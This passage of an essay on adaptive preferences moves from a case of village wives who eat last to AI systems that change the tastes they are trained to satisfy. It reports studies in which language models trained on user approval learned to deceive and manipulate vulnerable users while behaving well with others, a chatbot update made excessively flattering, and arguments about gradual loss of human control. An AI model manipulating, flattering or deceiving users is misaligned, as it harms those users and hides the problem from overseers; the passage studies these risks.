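People find it hard to run this test on themselves. Narayan suggests that women may see their position more realistically where oppression is blatant than where it is subtle and doesn't feel like oppression. In *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, Volpp argues that people in the West have come to see the subordination of women as integral only to certain cultures, and that this view hides the forces besides culture that affect women's lives. A visitor who hears that a man in a village beats his wife might blame the village's culture, but blame only the man if he lived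 in the visitor's own country.

Lord Cromer, who governed Egypt for Britain, is a notorious example. *Rose-Tinted Patriarchy* describes how he used the picture of Ottoman women as passive victims to justify empire. Back in Britain, he became president of a league that campaigned against giving women the vote. His hypocrisy is a reason to distrust his account of why Britain should rule Egyptian women, though it doesn't show that they were well treated. Scholars are open to suspicion too. According to *Feminism without Borders*, feminist scholarship is part of relations of power, which it may resist or implicitly support.

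Symmetry leaves open whether to trust everyone more or doubt everyone more. Marsh recommends leaning towards trust about disability, partly because of moral risk. If disabled people are right about their lives and others dismiss what they say, the dismissal is painful and disrespectful. He grants that too much optimism could also hurt them if it led society to give them less help. With hunger, wrongly believing someone does more harm, since she may fall ill. But an observer can weigh her and test her blood, so he has evidence about her health that doesn't depend on either culture's opinion of wives.

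### Khader's procedure

Development workers often have to act before anyone has settled these questions. For them, Khader's 2011 book offers a procedure, which in outline has four steps:

1. The worker comes to suspect that a preference is adaptive, because it seems incompatible with basic flourishing.
2. She finds out what the preference is for, and what the person gains and gives up by acting on it.
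3. She deliberates with the person about whether it harms her and what a good life needs.
4. If something should change, they change the person's options together.

Suppose a nurse runs a clinic near a village where wives eat last. She weighs her patients and finds that most of the wives are underweight and their husbands are not. Any doubt she has about the wives' endorsement of the custom should rest on this finding, not on her own dislike of the custom. If the wives were as well fed as their husbands, the order of the meal would give her no reason for doubt.

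Ruth then visits the kitchens. She might discover that the wives eat plenty while they cook and are thin because of intestinal worms, in which case she should treat the worms and leave the custom alone. But suppose the wives really don't get enough food. She learns that mothers-in-law watch the bread, that neighbours help a modest wife when she is ill, and that daughters of such wives marry well. Most of the women also believe that men need twice as much food. The woman herself says that serving her family is how she shows her love for them.

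When they talk, Ruth tells the woman what she has measured and why it worries her. The woman may reply that she knows she is tired, but that a clinic can't restore a wife's good name. Ruth may then realise that she had considered calories but not respect, and the woman may realise that her tiredness is not just a normal part of marriage. They could agree that the woman needs more food but doesn't need to eat earlier, a conclusion neither of them started with.

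The woman also knows which changes could work. She might advise Ruth to talk to the mothers-in-law rather than the husbands, and to serve a clinic meal that nursing mothers can accept without seeming greedy. Without this advice, Ruth might have given a public talk on women's rights, and the neighbours might have punished the wives who came.

The procedure can go wrong from the start because Ruth decides what looks suspicious. If she takes it for granted that men carry heavy loads, she may notice thin wives and overlook husbands who ruin their backs. She also controls the clinic's money and medicine, so the woman has a reason to agree with her. A wife who praises the custom to please her mother-in-law may criticise it to please the nurse, and Ruth may find the criticism easier to believe.

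Ruth could also bias the discussion without meaning to. If she takes every yes as insight and every no as another sign of adaptation, she will keep talking until the woman gives in. To avoid this, she would have to decide beforehand what answer would make her drop her suspicion, and be willing to accept it. A change could also affect other women in the village differently. The mother-in-law went hungry for years expecting to be served later, and a change that the younger wives welcome may deny her what she was promised.

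### Changing the conditions first

An outsider could skip the discussion, make it safe for wives to eat more, and see whether they do. Ruth might help the wives earn their own money, or persuade families to agree that nobody will think less of a wife who fills her plate. She then doesn't need to tell any wife that her preferences are defective. If the women were bargaining or only keeping up appearances, many of them will start to eat properly, and Ruth doesn't need to find out which it was. Narayan's support for education and jobs fits this approach, and so does Enoch's view that the state should prevent unjust conditions.

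But the result is hard to interpret. If the woman still takes a small plate after five years, she may value it for good reasons, or she may be unable to give up what she learned as a girl. East Germans' views on the state, for example, outlasted the communist government by decades. If she eats more, she may have wanted to all along, or the want may be new. The result also depends partly on Ruth, who chose which conditions to change.

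Ruth would still need something like Khader's second step, because she can't remove the penalties for eating more until she knows what they are. If she had paid the wives for sewing without asking questions, their husbands might have taken the money and their mothers-in-law might have kept watching the bread. Changing the conditions in turn makes up for a weakness in the discussion, because the woman can respond through what she does at home, long after Ruth has left.

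She might still refuse the food even if she has heard Ruth's reasons, has her own money and has nothing to fear from the neighbours. Ruth can keep offering it and treat her when she is ill, but on Narayan's standard nobody may force her to eat. Enoch would want to know whether she had made the preference her own, but would still count her sovereignty as a reason against forcing her. Her daughters are children and cannot yet have accepted the custom in a way that either view would count as consent, so whoever may protect children from harm may insist that they get enough to eat, even if their mother never does.

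## AI systems that influence the preferences they are meant to satisfy

Companies that make AI systems rely heavily on people's approval to check their work. They train chatbots partly on which answers people rate highly, and they train recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a news feed or video app, on what people click. But people's tastes can change as they use these systems. When approval rises, a company can't tell from that alone whether its system has become better at giving people what they want or has changed what they want.

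### Culture that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and states without a sudden takeover by machines. It describes culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete to spread. So far, they have needed people to carry them. Some spread because they help people and others because they exploit people's weaknesses, but a practice that severely damaged its community tended to disappear along with it. If AI systems come to produce, select and pass on much of culture, a practice could do people great harm and still spread.

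This argument assumes that someone can tell when a culture is harming its members. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want and value, and that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a source of meaning wrong or incomprehensible. They still hold that we can "meaningfully analyze how different cultural patterns affect human welfare."

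The claim is easy to defend for severe harms. Malnutrition is bad for the woman who eats last, whichever culture has the right values, and the worst outcomes Kulveit and colleagues fear include people losing the means to feed themselves. But they do not say what welfare consists of, and elsewhere they define alignment as how well a system satisfies what humans want. By that definition, a culture could become better aligned by teaching people to want whatever it provides. A society that fitted its members perfectly, like the one Pettigrew imagines, would also have nothing left to correct.

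The missing standard matters most for milder changes. Kulveit and colleagues expect many people to turn to AI companions for affection and patience that other people can't always give. A man might come to prefer his companion to his friends and be healthy and content. Someone who values friendship between people for its own sake will say he has lost something, while someone who looks only at his satisfaction will not. Kulveit and colleagues say that a future in which AI systems fill many such roles is not obviously bad in itself, but that it would leave people less able to steer their culture. Whether that loss of influence would make the man's life worse is a separate question.

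Cultural evolution never protected people strongly from harmful customs, and Kulveit and colleagues call the protection imperfect. It worked against practices that ruined whole communities, but foot-binding lasted for centuries because the families who practised it could still marry, raise children and farm. AI may weaken this protection, but people have long had to find other ways to notice customs that harm some of them.

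### When changing tastes pays better than serving them

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to people's preferences, and researchers often model it as a Markov decision process. In this model, a system takes one action after another, each action can change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that the scoring stays fixed. Their "dynamic reward" version has five parts:

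- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include her preferences, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions the system can take
- T, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the system's action
- R_θ, the score that the person would give a step if she were in cognitive state θ

Because T covers the person as well as the world, the system's actions can change who does the scoring. In their main example, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. Bob scores each step as follows:

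| | The system leaves him alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by the tastes he has at the time, as users do when they click on something or ignore it. If the system leaves his tastes alone for three steps, it scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories every time, it scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over n steps the totals are 10n and 100n − 200, so changing Bob's tastes scores higher than serving the ones he has whenever there are at least three steps.

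Bob really likes what he sees at the end, but if he had scored all three steps with his original tastes, the total would have been −300. Each score accurately reflects Bob's preferences at a different time, and the two scores support opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

They also prove a more general result for cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the system plans far enough ahead and can earn a higher long-run average score from the changed person than it ever could from the person as she was, the best policy will change her, because later gains make up for any early losses.

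Making the system plan only one step ahead would protect Bob, because the first conspiracy theory scores −100. But the system would keep recommending clickbait, which users enjoy at first and which makes them lose trust in the recommendations only later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer-term planning.

Carroll and colleagues mention *Sour Grapes* in their review of earlier work. Neither the fox nor Bob intends to change, but the height of the fox's trellis doesn't depend on what the fox wants, whereas Bob's options come from a system that scores better if he changes. Bob is therefore closer to the subjects of Berlin's ruler, who conditions people to want less, except that nobody need have planned the change in Bob. Training finds the policy with the highest total score, and the designers may not know that it works by changing people.

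The model combines changes in what people value with changes in what they believe, which earlier parts of the debate tried to separate. Bob may like conspiracy theories because his taste in entertainment has changed or because he now thinks they are true. Carroll and colleagues accept that a change of belief should generally not count as a change in what someone values. They use the broad term "cognitive state" because engineers' methods for learning people's preferences can't reliably distinguish the two.

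### The same numbers with the opposite lesson

Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, which she scores at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. Once the nudge has worked, she is energetic, scores further nudges at 100, and even wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired.

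Many readers will want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, although some will think Diana is entitled to her evening on the couch. The numbers are identical in both cases, so a rule based only on them can't give different answers. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the correct behaviour.

An AI assistant in the village could produce the same pattern by repeatedly telling the woman who eats last about families who eat together. She might be offended for a month and then grateful for the rest of her life. Her gratitude can't show whether the assistant informed her or wore her down, for the same reason that the gay man's gratitude to his elders couldn't vindicate them. To tell which, an observer would have to know whether what the assistant told her was true, whether she could have stopped listening, and whether she had a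 chance to compare the two customs for herself.

### Eight answers to the question of whose judgment counts

A designer who knows that tastes can change has to decide which tastes the system should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding this, using three examples: Bob, clickbait, and a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the Parfit example, a man called Derek longs to be a poet. His assistant can encourage him, but if he becomes one, he will be unhappy and wish he had not.

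| The system tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's tastes at each moment | It turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The tastes the person ends up with | It does the same to Bob, even if it can act only once |
| The tastes the person started with | It makes Derek a poet and keeps him one after he has come to hate it |
| The tastes the person would have had at each moment without the system | It makes Derek a poet, and it can't help people develop beyond where they would have got alone |
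| The person's tastes at each moment, without altering how they develop | Often the only thing it may do is nothing |
| The person's present tastes, looking one step ahead | It serves clickbait |
| One set of tastes that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and satisfying it may still change the person |
| All the tastes the person could come to have, acting only if none of them rates the result below doing nothing | For both Bob and Diana, it may do nothing |

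Judging everything by a person's original tastes isn't safe, even though the system then gains nothing by making her easier to please. Derek's original ambition is to be a poet, so the system makes him one, and this is what changes him. The rule can also trap people. If the system first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him that way, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again.

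Many chatbots learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles satisfying the preferences a person ends up with, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

The most cautious rule, in the last row, is a proposal of Carroll and colleagues' own. With π for the system's policy, π₀ for doing nothing, and EU_θ for the expected total score given by a person in cognitive state θ, it requires:

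EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

The system must choose a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues relate the rule to a discussion of nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Bob's case would pass that test. Pettigrew replied that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after, and the rule extends his idea to every state the person could reach.

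This rule would allow more in the village than it does for Bob. The woman might welcome a clinic meal for nursing mothers today, and still welcome it if she came to think that wives should eat with their husbands. The rule could forbid a campaign against eating last, because she would reject it today. It can therefore be used to choose help that people can accept without settling who is right about the custom. Its weakness is that it rules out anything she would reject after some possible change in her preferences, even a change that only lies or threats would bring about.

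Carroll and colleagues show that each of the eight rules fails in some invented case. They assume that the system knows exactly how each person's tastes work, and their cases don't show how often each rule would fail in practice or whether some are worse than others. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

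### From examples to real systems

The 2024 model let researchers state precisely what might go wrong, and later studies have looked for it in language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models using simulated users' approval as the reward. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who were open to it. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so their average behaviour across all users would have looked reassuring. However, the users were programs, and the researchers had decided how gullible to make them.

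In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This is closer to Bob's case than the simulation is, because the approval came from real people. The episode doesn't show that the flattery changed anyone's lasting preferences.

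### What 1.5 million conversations showed

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such change in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could lead her to believe the forest is scrubland, press her into the view that economic needs come first although she cares more about the forest, or write her a letter to the council that doesn't express her position.

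One conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe case for beliefs would be a chatbot confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades came within one level of the grades given by people.

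Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or roughly 1,100 of the 1.5 million. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software. In the typical case about values, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and the chatbot gave a verdict instead of helping them work out what they cared about.

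The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, about 720, users had adopted false beliefs and in some cases acted on them. In 0.018 per cent, about 270, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs in this sample that users' value judgments had been distorted, but they point out that people may not notice such a change or may never come back to mention it.

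To see how users felt about these conversations, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample:

| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe potential for distortion | Signs that distortion had happened |
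|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

### What a thumbs-up can and cannot show

The way the researchers identified cases explains much of why users in the table seem to object when a chatbot leads them away from their own values but not when it leads them to believe something false. They recognised distorted actions and value judgments largely by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. For false beliefs, the signs included users thanking the chatbot for opening their eyes, and most of these users still held the beliefs when the conversation ended.

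The results therefore show that ratings can capture a mistake once the user has recognised it. Someone who sent the wrong message to her sister finds out when her sister stops answering. Someone who now wrongly believes that his colleagues are spying on him thinks the chatbot has helped him and sincerely rates it highly, as the fox would rate whoever told him that the grapes were sour. A company that relied on ratings would learn about the message but count the delusion as a success.

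There are other reasons to be cautious about the ratings. Users chose whether to rate, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the chatbot's patience and ignored its advice. The researchers also couldn't compare each conversation with a version in which the chatbot had held back. And a conversation with the potential for harm may not have caused any. If a shy man asks for help with a letter to his father, sends it, and is glad he did, the letter may still express what he wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues mention that people may also have a robust wish to defer to others, which is not always a mistake.

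Each rating also reflected the user's judgment at a single moment. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated sample over the period, particularly from about June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had changed, its users had changed, or different kinds of users were leaving ratings.

Companies can train a chatbot on scores from a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model. They wrote 360 prompts to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing more strictly by its scores made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So this model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not reward disempowerment as users'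 ratings might have, but did not reliably discourage it either.

Sharma and colleagues' standard also takes a person's values as its starting point. If the woman who eats last asked a chatbot to help her explain to her daughter why wives should wait to eat, and it wrote exactly what she would have said, her action would fit her values. The study would find nothing wrong, which is correct by its own definition. Its standard can detect when a chatbot pulls someone away from her values, but not when her culture gave her values that serve her badly.

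### Limiting how much a system may change people

One remedy is to let a system satisfy people's tastes only if it leaves the tastes themselves alone. Carroll and colleagues write this limit as:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

The left side is the probability that the person's cognitive states take a given course while the system follows policy π, and the right side is the same probability if the system does nothing. The limit works in Bob's case because showing him conspiracy theories changes the course of his tastes. But almost anything a chatbot tells people can change them a little, so the limit would rule out most uses. A designer could instead permit a small difference, but would then have to decide how to measure it and how much to permit.

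Either version needs a baseline, because influence is always influence compared with something. Researchers who study social media have compared recommender systems with a feed in order of posting, with other recommender systems, with random selection and with having no platform at all. Suppose that after a year on a new video system, 40 per cent of users mainly want political videos. The other figures are also invented:

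| What users would have had instead | Share who would mainly want political videos | Influence of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| No video service | 10% | 30 points |
| Videos in order of posting | 25% | 15 points |
| The company's previous system | 38% | 2 points |

If the rule allowed 5 points, the new system would pass only when compared with the previous one. A company that always used its previous system as the baseline could then shift tastes by 2 points with each version, or 20 points over ten versions, without breaking the rule.

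Without an assistant, the woman's village would still shape her wishes, so having no system is not a neutral baseline either. A limit on the assistant's influence would protect those wishes as if they were her own. The limit also can't distinguish informing from manipulating. If one of the infibulated Sudanese women asked an assistant whether her urination was normal, a true answer might change what she wanted for her daughters. The limit would count that change against the assistant just as if a lie had caused it.

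### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment. A ranking of options leaves out most of the content of people's values, and people form many of their preferences from deeper values, norms and reasons. Rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent but does not determine which ones are acceptable. They propose instead that an AI system meet standards suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

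This can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the numbers could not. Diana has taken on a trainer, and people expect trainers to push reluctant clients. As long as she agreed to the nudges and can cancel them, the trainer is doing its job. Bob uses a news service, which people do not expect to turn them into conspiracy theorists. A reasonable standard for such a service would forbid misleading its users, whatever they later thought of it. Neither judgment requires deciding which version of Diana or Bob is the real one. Sharma and colleagues make a related comparison with doctors. Because doctors greatly influence what patients believe and choose, medical ethics requires them to respect patients' autonomy and act in their interests.

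The same difficulty arises when people write the standards. In the village, the mothers-in-law would have a say in what a good assistant tells young wives, and both groups might agree that it should not discuss other families' meals. People's preferences about how an assistant should behave have the same history as their other preferences, and a negotiation can't be fairer than the conditions under which people take part. The approach helps most with duties that people from many cultures already expect of advisers, such as not lying.

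### How a system differs from an inherited culture

When a company trains a system to win users' approval, that approval becomes weaker evidence that the system's answers are good for them. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers are good for the user and half are bad, and that users approve of 80 per cent of the good ones and 50 per cent of the bad ones. An answer that a user approves of then has about a 62 per cent chance of being good. Suppose training then replaces the bad answers that users disliked with bad answers that they like, so that half the answers are still bad but users approve of 90 per cent of the bad ones. The overall approval rate rises from 65 to 85 per cent, but an approved answer now has only a 47 per cent chance of being good, so approval has become slight evidence that an answer is bad.

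Unlike the village's custom, an AI system has an owner. A company decides what to train its system on, keeps records of the decision and may earn more when users come back. This makes it easier to ask, in the spirit of Williams's critical theory principle, whose power produced the users' acceptance. An owner can also change a system more quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. But the owner also controls the evidence. Sharma and colleagues could study Claude because Anthropic holds the conversations. They have published their grading instructions so that others can make comparisons, but researchers outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations.

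The greatest advantage is that people can test a system before they live with it, using an experiment that no one could run on the village. Researchers could ask volunteers what they want, randomly assign some of them to use a chatbot for several months, and ask again. They could then take the chatbot away, explain how it had been trained, and see which of the new preferences people still stood by. They could check the volunteers' health, friendships and knowledge of the facts instead of relying on their ratings. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, one led by Hannah Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau. Neither found clear long-term benefits to psychological and social health or well-being.

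Such trials would have to be large to detect harm that affects only one user in several thousand, and long to detect harm that develops slowly. Companies also replace their systems so often that the results of a trial lasting years would apply to a system nobody uses any more. And trials work best with adults, who already have preferences when the trial starts. A child who learns to talk and argue partly with a chatbot has no earlier preferences for researchers to compare with her later ones, and once most families have such a system, there may be few children growing up without one to serve as a comparison group.
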